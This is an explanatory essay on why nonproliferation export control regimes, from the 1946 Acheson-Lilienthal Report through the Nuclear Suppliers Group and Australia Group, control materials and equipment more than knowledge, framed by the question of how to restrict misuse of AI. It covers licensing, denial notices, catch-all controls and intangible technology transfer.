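# Why nonproliferation regimes control materials and equipment more than knowledge, and what this implies for AI

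## What a weapons programme needs, and how control began with secrecy

Nonproliferation policy aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from spreading to more states and to non-state groups. Its tools include treaties and export control regimes, which are informal groups of supplier states that agree on common lists and rules and apply them through their own laws. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear exports, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. In both, member governments require companies to get a licence before exporting listed materials or equipment, and officials check who will use them. They also license some know-how, but those controls are weaker, and much of the underlying science is available in any university library.

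Nonproliferation regimes control materials and equipment more than knowledge, although nobody can build a weapon without knowing how. Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now explain technical subjects to anyone who asks, and people who worry about misuse disagree over what to restrict. One option is to limit what the models know. Another is to rely on controlling physical things, such as the advanced chips that AI runs on or the materials that a would-be weapon-maker has to buy. Nuclear history is the usual precedent, but it is less clear-cut than people who cite it tend to assume. The United States, which built the first nuclear bombs, began by trying to keep the knowledge secret.

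### What a programme needs

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) includes an early inventory of what made up the American monopoly on atomic weapons. Most writers call it *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, the State Department official whose committee commissioned it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the five-man board that wrote it. The inventory lists stockpiles and raw materials, the plants that made the ingredients and the bombs, a large group of skilled people, a broad theoretical knowledge of the field, and "know-how obtainable only in the actual practice of making atomic weapons".

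In present-day terms, those are five inputs. Materials means above all fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Equipment means the plants that produce it and the machines inside them. Explicit knowledge is what people can write down and copy. Tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice and personal instruction, which is hard to write down; the board did not use the word, but it drew the same distinction in its remark about know-how. Organised people are the workforce that a government can pay, direct and keep together for years. Chemical and biological programmes need the same five inputs, though many of their materials and machines are ordinary civilian goods.

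Acheson's committee tried to estimate how much time explicit knowledge alone would save a rival. It considered a country that already had the industry, scientists and raw materials to build a weapon within five years. The mostly theoretical information that Washington would have to disclose in early international talks might, the committee thought, save that country as much as a year. A slower programme would gain nothing appreciable. The board was vaguer. It thought theory might save a rival a year or so, or no significant time, and that a rival with all of the theory would still face a major programme lasting many years. These were guesses, and the board admitted that it did not know what rivals had planned or already knew. But they came from people with full access to the wartime project, and they imply that most of the difficulty would remain for a rival that had the documents.

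The board's list suggests what a foreign supplier can withhold, though the board did not ask that question. Materials and equipment are the easiest. A supplier can refuse to ship them, and the buyer must then find another seller or learn to make them at home. Refusal is most effective when there are few other sellers. A supplier can also withhold tacit knowledge by declining to train engineers or send consultants. This delays the buyer, but its own staff can learn the skill by trial and error. Withholding explicit knowledge works only while everyone who has it keeps quiet. Once someone publishes it or a spy passes it on, nobody can take it back. The organised people a programme needs are mostly the buyer's own citizens, and a foreigner can do little about them beyond turning away students.

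### The Atomic Energy Act and the Soviet test

Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* a year after Hiroshima. The Act put atomic energy under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a legal category called "restricted data", which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and using that material to generate power. This data was secret by default until the Commission decided that publishing it would do no harm.

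Anyone who passed on restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison. If the intent was to injure the United States, the sentence could be life imprisonment or death, but only if the jury recommended it. The FBI had to investigate people before they could have access to the data. Congress also barred exchanging information with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until it had declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards were in place. It made no exception for Britain and Canada, which had shared in the wartime work.

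Congress controlled goods as well as knowledge. The same Act made the Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and of every plant able to produce it in militarily useful amounts. It required a licence to move or export more than trivial quantities of uranium ore and forbade all private exports of fissionable material. The policy differed from later practice in its treatment of knowledge, which *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, describes as a continuation of the "comprehensive, rigid controls" of the wartime project.

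*The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a Physics Today review of historian Alex Wellerstein's book on the subject, recounts that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued for controlling nuclear materials more than documents. While a congressional committee was drafting the law, General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime project, leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Without that leak, according to the review, the category of restricted data might never have existed.

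Three years later, the United States lost the monopoly that the policy was meant to protect. Carl Robichaud, who makes grants in nuclear security, describes in Asterisk a 1949 American intelligence report that put the most likely date of a first Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at 1950. The Soviet Union tested one within months of the report. The test does not show that secrecy was worthless. Soviet intelligence had sources inside the American project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and the Soviet programme might have taken longer without their information, though nobody can know. Wellerstein, in an interview with D'Agostino (2021), acknowledged that some explicit information, the kind people call secrets, does have value.

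Policy followed slowly. In October 1951, *Public Law 235* (1951) amended the Act to let the Commission share certain restricted data with other nations, subject to a determination by the President and notice to a congressional committee. The larger change came two years later and drew on ideas that officials in Washington had known since before the Act passed.

### The plan to own the uranium

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 started from the physical fact that uranium is "the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction". Uranium occurs in high concentrations only under special geological conditions. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protecting against its misuse would be vastly harder. Because it depended on uranium, controls could focus on that material. The board rejected the popular belief that the bomb depended on "a few simple, static secrets",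 and thought that no likely discovery would end uranium's special role.

The board then sorted activities into "safe" and "dangerous". It called an activity dangerous if it offered a solution to one of the three major problems of making atomic weapons: getting the raw materials, producing fissionable material in sufficient quality and quantity, and turning that material into a weapon. An international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would take over the dangerous activities everywhere. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, work the mines, and run the plants that produced fissionable material. Nations and private laboratories could do the rest, including most research, medical work with radioactive tracers, and running small reactors on leased fuel.

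The board favoured outright ownership because it thought inspectors would spot a forbidden operation far more easily than the misuse of a lawful one. If nations kept their own mines and merely promised to use them peacefully, an inspector would have to judge the purpose of each one. Under the board's plan, only the Authority could lawfully mine, so the existence of any other mine would be a warning. Much of later nonproliferation practice rests on a weaker version of this idea, that physical activities are visible in a way that intentions aren't.

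The plan treated knowledge differently. The United States would release it in stages, beginning with theory and ending with weapons research, until no atomic secrets remained. If the scheme collapsed midway, the American advantage would "depend upon material things", because the plants and stockpiles would still be on American soil. But the plan also restricted some knowledge. The board listed research on atomic explosives as dangerous, alongside mining and enrichment, and intended the Authority to have a monopoly on it.

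No government ever tried the plan. Robichaud judges that it had little chance amid the tensions of the early Cold War, partly because neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a shared threat. The plan's account of where control could work still endured.

### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations much of what the board had told Acheson. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) said that the monopoly had ended several years before and that the knowledge several nations now had "will eventually be shared by others--possibly all others". He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electric power.

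The speech described a bank of material but no system of inspection, and Eisenhower even counted it a virtue that the idea could begin without one. The exchange of technology for inspection that people now associate with Atoms for Peace took shape afterwards. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history of nuclear export controls drawn from British archives, records that the United States declassified information on atomic energy after the speech and that commercial exports gradually followed. Reactor technology spread further at a large scientific conference in Geneva in 1955, which Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence* treats as an instrument of American foreign policy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, and its safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful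 use, became a condition of access. The United States kept weapons data restricted and released the civilian science, which it could not have kept to itself for long.

The peace researcher Sophia Hatz and a co-author call this a grand bargain, in which states got access to peaceful technology in return for oversight. They add that it sped up proliferation in some cases. Timing was part of the problem. Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, before the IAEA existed, so, as Stewart notes, the reactor came with no safeguards.

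### The treaty bargain and the Indian test

States began signing the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT) in July 1968. The treaty divides its members into nuclear-weapon states, which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and all others, which promise not to acquire one. Two of its articles set out the bargain on nuclear trade.

Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member agrees not to supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with fissionable material, or with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, for peaceful purposes unless safeguards apply. Under Article IV, all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information".

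The treaty mentions information in its article on sharing but not in III.2, which sets conditions on supply. A state that exports a reactor must therefore make sure safeguards apply, but III.2 puts no matching duty on a state that teaches reactor physics. Article I does place some limit on sharing weapons knowledge, because in it the nuclear-weapon states promise not to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make a bomb. But that promise is general, with no list of what it covers and no inspectors to verify it, so the negotiators set a checkable condition on supplying goods but not on sharing information.

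In the early 1970s a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, met to interpret the phrase "especially designed or prepared". They drew up a trigger list of nuclear items whose export requires safeguards in the receiving state. The list was short and bound only parties to the NPT, which at the time included neither France, a major exporter, nor India.

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion, using technology that Canada and the United States had supplied. Stewart traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group to a conversation on 31 July that year between Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and his planning staff. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan to take part. Much of the reason for forming the group outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty was to include France, which had not joined it.

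The suppliers agreed quickly on a list and on most of the rules. A buyer's government had to protect the goods physically, accept limits on passing them on and give assurances that it would not use them for explosives. Suppliers would also show restraint in exporting plants for enrichment and reprocessing, the two routes to fissile material. They could not agree on whether a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities or only on the imported items. France refused the wider condition. The suppliers published their guidelines through the IAEA in February 1978 and did not meet again as a full group until 1991. They adopted the wider condition in 1992, the year France joined the NPT. Stewart therefore regards the 1970s group as an incomplete regime, finished only in the 1990s.

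### The regimes today

Other groups followed the same pattern, each prompted by a new alarm. Australia convened the Australia Group after Iraq, which had bought ingredients and equipment from Western companies, used chemical weapons against Iran. The leading Western economies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime to control the means of delivering weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, the Western committee that had restricted strategic trade with the Soviet bloc. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), in a presentation to that year's NPT review conference, gives the dates and memberships of the two nuclear bodies and compares their lists. The Zangger Committee's list covers material and equipment, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists also cover technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Several of the regimes also list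 dual-use items, which have both civilian and weapons uses.

| Regime | Founded | Subject | Current membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee | 1971–1974 | Nuclear material and equipment under NPT Article III.2 | 39 states |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear items and nuclear-related dual-use items | 48 states |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items useful for chemical and biological weapons | 42 states and the European Union |
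| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their components | 35 states |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies | 42 states |

Membership in all five is voluntary, but since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to maintain domestic controls, including export controls, to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and related materials.

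## How control lists and export licences work

Each member applies a regime's rules through its own law, so exporters deal with a national list and a national licensing office. The UK Government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025) puts military and dual-use goods in one document and sorts the dual-use goods into numbered categories, such as nuclear materials, electronics and computers. In the United States, the responsible agency depends on what is being exported. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates exports of nuclear equipment and material, the Department of Commerce handles dual-use items, and the Department of Energy regulates transfers of nuclear technology and assistance (NRC, *Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

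### "Especially designed or prepared"

A company selling nuclear equipment must first work out whether its product is on the trigger list. The test is whether the product is "especially designed or prepared", a phrase the NPT uses but never defines. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), its founders wanted a common meaning partly so that they could compete fairly for orders. They settled on a list instead of a definition. It names categories such as reactors, reprocessing plants and enrichment plants, and an annex describes the equipment in each. A listed item triggers safeguards, which must cover the nuclear material it produces, processes or uses.

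The annex has grown more detailed as technology has changed. Members added heavy water plants in 1978 and more on gas centrifuges in 1984, and in 1994 they made their largest expansion of the enrichment section. Detailed entries help exporters compare a product with a description, but the test is still what the maker designed the product for. The annex can therefore cover a pump designed for a reactor's cooling circuit, but not a general-purpose industrial pump, even if a reactor builder could use it.

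Dual-use goods therefore fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has its own trigger list in Part 1 of its guidelines and covers dual-use goods in Part 2. It adopted Part 2 in 1992, after Iraq had bought unlisted dual-use goods and used them to make trigger-list equipment. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts about 65 items on the first dual-use list.

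| | Part 1: trigger list | Part 2: dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| First published | 1978 | 1992 |
| Contents | Nuclear material, and items especially designed or prepared to process, use or produce fissile material | Industrial equipment, materials and instruments that also have non-nuclear uses |
| Style of entry | Illustrative, with notes to help governments interpret it | Definitive, with narrow technical descriptions |
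| Main promise | Formal assurances from the buyer's government | A statement from the end user, and an assurance about use |
| IAEA safeguards | A condition of supply to non-nuclear-weapon states | One factor in the licensing decision |

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the Nuclear Suppliers Group's own account of its rules, explains that members write the dual-use entries to cover only items that are "significant" and "controllable". "Controllable" presumably excludes goods so common that no group of suppliers could restrict them, even if they would be useful to a weapons programme.

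### What the buyer has to promise

If the item is on the trigger list, the exporting government seeks assurances from the buyer's government. The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) contains a version of the Part 1 guidelines, which the group has since revised. Under that version, the receiving government must formally rule out any explosive use, and a non-nuclear-weapon state must also have safeguards on all its nuclear activities, a condition suppliers adopted in 1992. Suppliers can make an exception to that safeguards requirement only when the transfer is essential for the safe operation of an existing facility and safeguards apply to that facility.

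The receiving government's obligations continue after delivery. If it transfers the items, the new recipient must give the same assurances. Transfers of enrichment equipment, weapon-usable material and a few other sensitive items also require the original supplier's consent. If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the receiving government rejects other ways of verifying how the items are used, the supplier may ask for them back.

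For a dual-use item, officials rely more on the end user. Part 2, as set out in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), tells suppliers to obtain a statement of how and where the end user will use the item, and an assurance that neither the item nor any replica will be used for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activity. Covering replicas matters because a capable buyer could copy an imported machine.

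A dishonest buyer can sign all of this, so officials also check whether the claims are plausible. They ask whether the item suits the stated use and whether that use suits the end user. They look for past illegal procurement, earlier refusals, and previously approved goods that the end user diverted. The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) adds questions about brokers and distributors, including whether they can supply an authenticated certificate naming both the importer and the ultimate end user. The guidelines also cover whether the end user can store and handle the item securely.

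### The decision and the notice of denial

Each exporting government decides alone whether to grant a licence. The Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on applications and has no mechanism for limiting supply. In the account that the IAEA published in 2026, the group's members describe refusals as rare but give no figures. They report that few NPT parties have ever been unable to get listed items, and that almost all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes.

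A government that refuses a licence for a listed dual-use item should notify the other members of the regime, because the buyer may try another supplier. Since 1992 members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have agreed not to approve a transfer that another member has refused without first consulting that member. The Australia Group has the same rule and calls it the "no undercut policy". It applies to exports that are "essentially identical" to the refused one, which means the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, going to the same consignee. After consulting, the second government may still approve the sale.

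Denials of dual-use exports can also affect trigger-list exports. Under Part 1, suppliers should be especially restrained with sensitive nuclear exports to a state if more than one member has an active dual-use denial against organisations there.

### The Australia Group's lists and catch-all controls

The Australia Group has five control lists, as Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, sets out:

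- chemicals that serve as ingredients for chemical weapons;
- dual-use chemical manufacturing facilities and equipment, with related technology and software;
- dual-use biological equipment, with related technology and software;
- human and animal pathogens and toxins;
- plant pathogens.

The lists cannot name everything a weapons programme might buy, so members also have catch-all controls, which let a government require a licence for an unlisted item when there is reason to think it is meant for one. In June 2002 the Australia Group became the first regime to put such a clause in its public guidelines, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 2004. Under the Australia Group's clause, an exporter needs a licence if its government warns it that an unlisted item may be for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows of such a purpose must tell the government, which then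 decides whether to require a licence.

A catch-all control covers any item, but it works only if someone knows or suspects that the item is meant for a prohibited use. Countries differ on how much knowledge they require. Czech law requires authorisation when an exporter "has grounds for suspecting" such a use (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). In *Nonproliferation* (2002), GAO, which audits for the United States Congress, found that some countries had to show that an exporter had absolute knowledge before they could require a licence or prosecute. American law required only that the exporter knew or suspected, but the Department of Commerce still found these cases hard to detect, investigate and prosecute.

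### A fictional order for a fermenter

A fermenter is a vessel for growing microorganisms under controlled conditions. Vaccine and enzyme makers use fermenters, and a biological weapons programme could too. Until June 2002 the Australia Group controlled fermenters of 100 litres or more. It then lowered the threshold to 20 litres, a change it announced in *New measures to fight the spread of Chemical and Biological Weapons*.

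Suppose that early in 2002 a trading company orders a 50-litre fermenter from a manufacturer in a member country. The company is acting for an agricultural institute in a country outside the group. The manufacturer checks the national list, sees that 50 litres is below the threshold, and ships the machine. No official examines the institute, and other members hear nothing about the sale. The manufacturer's government could intervene only if it had its own catch-all control and someone had grounds for concern.

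Suppose the same order arrives after the country has put the new threshold into its law. The fermenter is now on the list, so the manufacturer applies for a licence and the trading company has to identify the end user. Officials ask what the institute does, whether a 50-litre vessel fits that work, and whether another member has refused the institute before. If they find that the institute is a veterinary laboratory that makes animal vaccines, they might approve the sale. If the institute cannot explain why it needs the machine, they might refuse the licence and notify the other members. If the trading company then places the same order in a second member country, that country's government must consult the first government before approving it.

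The machine and the buyer are the same in both versions, but lowering the threshold involved an official in the sale. A numerical threshold works well here because anyone can read a vessel's capacity from its specification. Exporters and customs officers in all 33 countries then in the group could therefore agree on whether the control applied without judging anyone's motives.

However, a 50-litre fermenter for vaccines may be the same model as one for a weapons programme, so officials can tell the orders apart only by investigating the buyer. Any threshold also leaves smaller equipment unlisted, as a 15-litre fermenter would have been after June 2002. If one government had stopped the sale of such a fermenter under its catch-all control, a second government would not have had to consult it before approving the sale, because the group's no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals.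 The group only encourages members to share information about those refusals.

A lower threshold also means more licence applications from ordinary laboratories. The Australia Group called the change "a substantial increase in security" against terrorists seeking equipment, but did not estimate in its announcement how many more legitimate orders would need a licence.

### How members revise the lists

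The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page describes a three-year cycle for publishing changes. The group posts the changes that members agree on at each annual meeting, but treats them as preliminary. Every third year, it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. Each government chooses whether to act on the preliminary changes or wait for the IAEA text.

At the 2025 meeting, members amended the entry on turboexpanders, machines that cool gas by letting it expand. The Nuclear Suppliers Group told the 2026 NPT review conference that they had lowered the entry's range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines run, and had added helium. The IAEA published the 2023, 2024 and 2025 decisions together on 21 April 2026. A government that waited for that text would have applied the July 2023 changes almost three years after agreeing to them.

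National rule-making can take even longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export regulations revised to reflect nuclear group changes* describes a single American rule that adopted changes from both the June 2019 and June 2022 meetings, so the United States took at least three years to adopt the 2019 changes. During such gaps, a buyer can face different controls in different member countries.

Many amendments are small. In the changes it sent to the IAEA in 2019, the group replaced an outdated unit of mass because the old wording might have left a legal loophole. It also deleted an entry that an expanded trigger-list entry had made unnecessary. Members also narrow controls. In November 2025 the Zangger Committee clarified that exports of deuterium and heavy water need controls only if they are for use in nuclear reactors. That spares suppliers to other industries, but exporters have to know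 what the customer will do with the product, because examining it won't show whether controls apply.

### What the auditors found in 2002

Denial notices work only if governments send them. The GAO found that the United States had refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's lists since 1996 without reporting any of the refusals to the group. The buyers were in countries such as China, India and Syria, and fifteen of the cases involved chemicals that could serve as ingredients for toxic agents. The State Department argued that it did not have to report the refusals because the government had made them for reasons unrelated to chemical and biological weapons. Officials at the group's secretariat thought members should report every refusal of a listed item, whatever the reason, so that other members would not undercut it by approving the same sale.

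Other governments may have reported even less. Forty-five per cent of members in one regime and 65 per cent in another had never reported a denial. Three countries accounted for two thirds of the 951 denials reported across the four regimes in the audit. Some of the governments that reported none may have received few applications. But Australia, France and Japan, among others, discouraged companies from applying when officials expected to refuse, and they sent no denial notices for these informal refusals.

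The auditors could not establish how often members undercut one another either. The Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group all had a no-undercut rule, but none of them collected information on approved licences. A member that had refused a sale might never learn that another had allowed it. One State Department official defended the arrangement as "self-policing". The Zangger Committee, which the audit did not cover, had confidential annual returns on exports or licences, though only for sales to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT, according to its history, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

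The regimes also had no means of enforcing their rules. In January 2001 Russia shipped fuel to the Tarapur reactors in India, although India did not have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. Russia relied on the exception for safe operation. At a special meeting the month before, 32 of the 34 Nuclear Suppliers Group members attending had declared that the shipment would be inconsistent with Russia's commitments, but they could only protest.

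The rules of nonproliferation regimes are hard to change because each regime decides by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. American officials told auditors that this sometimes suited them, because it let the United States stop proposals it opposed.

The State Department replied that the audit had revealed no shortcomings "of nonproliferation significance". The auditors pointed to Tarapur, which was a good example, but neither side could measure how much the weaknesses mattered. None of the governments the auditors contacted had explicit criteria for judging whether a regime was effective. The audit is also 24 years old, and some of the reporting failures may have been fixed since, though the regimes still rely on consensus and national discretion.

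### The regimes since 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made consensus harder. Brockmann describes the regimes that include Russia as "increasingly bogged down" by the invasion's repercussions. Russia and Ukraine both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Zangger Committee, so either country can block a decision in both groups.

Technical work has still continued. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, Tropepi (2026) told the NPT review conference on behalf of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's chair that the group had agreed changes to its lists at its 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings. The Zangger Committee's heavy water amendment also needed consensus. Members can still agree on technical corrections, but these agreements are weak evidence that they can agree on harder questions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps its discussions confidential, so outsiders cannot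 count the proposals that failed.

The Australia Group is the only one of the four main regimes that does not include Russia, and Brockmann credits it with the most consistent record of agreeing on list changes, but he finds that it has made no major reform in ten years. At its June 2026 meeting, the Australia Group (2026) updated its lists again and named Russia, Iran and North Korea when discussing proliferation concerns. It also welcomed Albania and Montenegro, which in 2025 became the first states since Kazakhstan in 2015 to declare that they would follow its rules without joining.

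Many governments outside the regimes regard them as unfair. The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions proposed by China on the "peaceful uses" of technology in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states understood them as criticism of suppliers' clubs that choose their own members. Some regime members are also turning to controls they impose alone or agree in smaller groups, often with economic competition in mind. Brockmann warns that this could leave governments with fewer staff and less political will for the regimes, particularly on technologies such as artificial intelligence that concern several regimes at once.

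## How the regimes control know-how, and where those controls stop

A licence requirement for a centrifuge would achieve little if its maker could freely send the buyer the drawings and an engineer to explain them. Export control regimes therefore cover know-how too. Under the version of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Part 1 guidelines that the IAEA published in 2016, technology "directly associated" with a trigger-list item gets "as great a degree of scrutiny and control as will the item itself". A supplier should seek the same formal assurances from the buyer's government before sending the drawings as before shipping the machine. However, the rule applies only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so a government whose laws do not cover conversations or lectures can leave them uncontrolled without breaking the group's rules.

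### What counts as technology

The group defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item. Development includes everything before production, from early design research to testing prototypes, and use includes installing, maintaining and repairing the item. The information can be technical data, which is written or recorded in blueprints, formulae, specifications, manuals and the like, or technical assistance, which people provide through instruction, training, working knowledge or consulting. In *The Challenge of Software and Technology Transfers to Non-Proliferation Efforts*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bromley and Maletta (2018) treat technical data as explicit knowledge and technical assistance as tacit knowledge. The definition therefore includes both kinds of knowledge that the Acheson-Lilienthal board distinguished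 in 1946.

The other main regimes use nearly the same wording, which they modelled on CoCom's. In the 1970s CoCom's members agreed to control technology for everything on their lists "insofar as national legislation allowed", and in the early 1990s they narrowed this to technology "required" for a listed item. The Wassenaar Arrangement defines "required" technology as the portion needed to reach the performance that the list controls. If members list a machine tool for its accuracy, instructions for achieving that accuracy need a licence, but instructions for changing the oil do not. Someone has to decide which parts of every document need a licence, and Bromley and Maletta found that EU governments could disagree about this.

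The control depends on a listed item, but the regimes' lists did not expressly include technology for nuclear weapons themselves, as Stewart, Williams and Gillard (2016) pointed out in *Examining intangible controls*, a report from King's College London. Nuclear-armed states have their own secrecy laws, such as the American law on restricted data. Stewart and colleagues thought a listing would still help, because if a design leaked, other governments would have a legal basis for acting against anyone who sent it abroad.

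### The public domain and basic research

The regimes exempt two large bodies of knowledge. The first is information "in the public domain", which the Nuclear Suppliers Group defines as technology or software made available without restrictions on its further spread. Copyright does not count as a restriction, so a copyrighted textbook is exempt.

The exemption is hard to avoid, because requiring a licence to send a journal article abroad would burden the sender without keeping the article from a recipient who can download it. But it also means that publishing information can end the control on it for everyone. The group's definition applies whether or not the person who released the information had the right to do so. Stewart and colleagues proposed withdrawing the exemption for information directly related to weapons of mass destruction, and penalising people who wilfully or negligently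 put controlled information into the public domain. They accepted that trying to limit open publication would raise free speech questions.

The second exemption covers "basic scientific research", meaning experimental or theoretical work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective". The exemption depends on the purpose of the research, and much research has more than one. A university group studying how a metal behaves under radiation may want to understand the metal, while the partner funding the work wants better reactor fuel. The exemption would obstruct harmless collaboration if read narrowly, but would let useful technology out without a licence if read broadly. Stewart and colleagues found that institutions applied it inconsistently, largely because people did not understand it. The question reached the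 Dutch courts in a dispute over influenza research.

One proposed remedy is to ask how mature a technology is instead of what the research is for. NASA's scale of technology readiness levels runs from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where a complete system has been proven in operation. Stewart and colleagues suggested ending the exemption at about level 4 or 5, when researchers start validating a technology in a laboratory or a realistic setting. Idiart, who advised Airbus on export compliance, writes in *The Role of Intangible Transfer of Technology* that the French authorities adopted a version of this, requiring a licence application for technical data on controlled products from level 5 upwards, with exceptions, particularly for technology related to weapons of mass destruction.

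A readiness scale is easier to apply than a judgement about motive, but a weapons programme could still use foreign researchers to develop early concepts. Readiness can also only be measured for a particular use, so a researcher would have to know which listed item to measure the work against. Checking it against every listed item could be a heavy burden for a university.

### Controlling knowledge through the plant

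The Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines covered a narrower range of know-how. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978) defines technology as technical data "in physical form" that the supplying country considers important to enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water plants. The definition did not cover training and advice. Even so, Belgium, Japan and Switzerland each wrote that they could not yet fully apply the principles on technology because they lacked the necessary laws.

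A state could also import one plant, study it, and build a second with no imported parts. Safeguards on the imported plant alone would not cover the copy. The suppliers' 1978 guidelines therefore required a state that received such a plant, its major critical components or the related technology to accept IAEA safeguards on any plant "of the same type" that it built during an agreed period. Plants were of the same type if they used the same or similar physical or chemical processes. The agreed period had to cover later plants that started up within at least 20 years of the first one's start-up.

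Suppose a state imported a gas centrifuge plant that began operating in 1980, and in 1995 opened a second one that its own engineers had designed. The guidelines set up a "conclusive presumption" that the second plant used the transferred technology, so the state could not avoid safeguards by proving that its engineers had worked everything out independently. The presumption would not have applied to a gaseous diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by a different process.

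Under this clause, inspectors did not have to prove where somebody had learned something, which is one of the hardest problems in controlling know-how. They needed to know only what kind of plant a state had and when the plant started. But the clause bound only states that had accepted it as a condition of a purchase. Pakistan accepted no such condition for the centrifuge designs that Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, took from the European enrichment company URENCO. The clause also could not help inspectors find hidden plants. It became less important after 1992, when suppliers began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities, including any plants it built later.

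For enrichment plants, the group has since also tried to stop buyers from learning how to build another. Under the 2016 text, suppliers of established enrichment technology should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology". They should also ask the buyer to agree to receive the plant under conditions that "do not permit or enable replication". Under this arrangement, which diplomats call a "black box", the buyer still gets the information it needs to install the plant, run it safely and satisfy its regulators.

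In a black-box arrangement, suppliers provide centrifuges but withhold the knowledge of how to make them, which is the opposite of what one would expect from a system that controls goods more than know-how. This is probably because inspectors can monitor a plant whose location they know, whereas a state that can make its own centrifuges could build another plant in secret. The arrangement also depends on controlling goods, since a buyer that cannot make replacement parts has to keep returning to its supplier.

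The group's members argued over the rule for years. Khan's network had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and in February 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that members refuse to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to any state without a working full-scale plant. Some members feared for their commercial options, and others saw the proposal as an attack on the right to peaceful technology under the NPT. They produced a draft with the black box condition in November 2008 and adopted a version of that draft in 2011. McGoldrick, in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*, written before the final agreement, doubted that the American proposal addressed the problem that had prompted it. Khan's network operated outside the group, and since the 1970s no member had transferred such technology to a state that did not already have it.

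McGoldrick thought that offering states nuclear fuel, or a share in a foreign enrichment plant on black box terms, might do more to discourage them from building their own enrichment plants. Russia had already made such offers. The final rule also lets suppliers that are partners in a joint enrichment enterprise exchange enabling technology if they agree to. The black box condition applies to a newly developed process only once the partners are about to deploy a prototype.

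### Rules for transfers without a shipment

The words "in physical form" suited a period when, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Adapting Export Controls*, nuclear information moved on paper and blueprints. Intangible technology transfer means passing on controlled know-how without a physical shipment, for example by email, shared server, teaching or consulting. According to Bromley and Maletta, most companies in 2000, even those with offices around the world, found it hard to communicate electronically across borders, but by 2003 licensing authorities were seeing a significant rise in controlled software and data sent electronically.

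Between 2001 and 2004, governments changed their rules for controlling technology. In 2001 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed that national laws should let governments control listed software and technology however they are transferred. In June 2002 the Australia Group agreed for the first time to control the intangible transfer of information and knowledge that could help a chemical or biological weapons programme. Britain's power to control transfers of technology by any means came into force on 1 May 2004, according to the government's guidance, *Export of technology*. A few days earlier, the UN Security Council had adopted Resolution 1540, which includes technology in its definition of the "related materials" that states must control.

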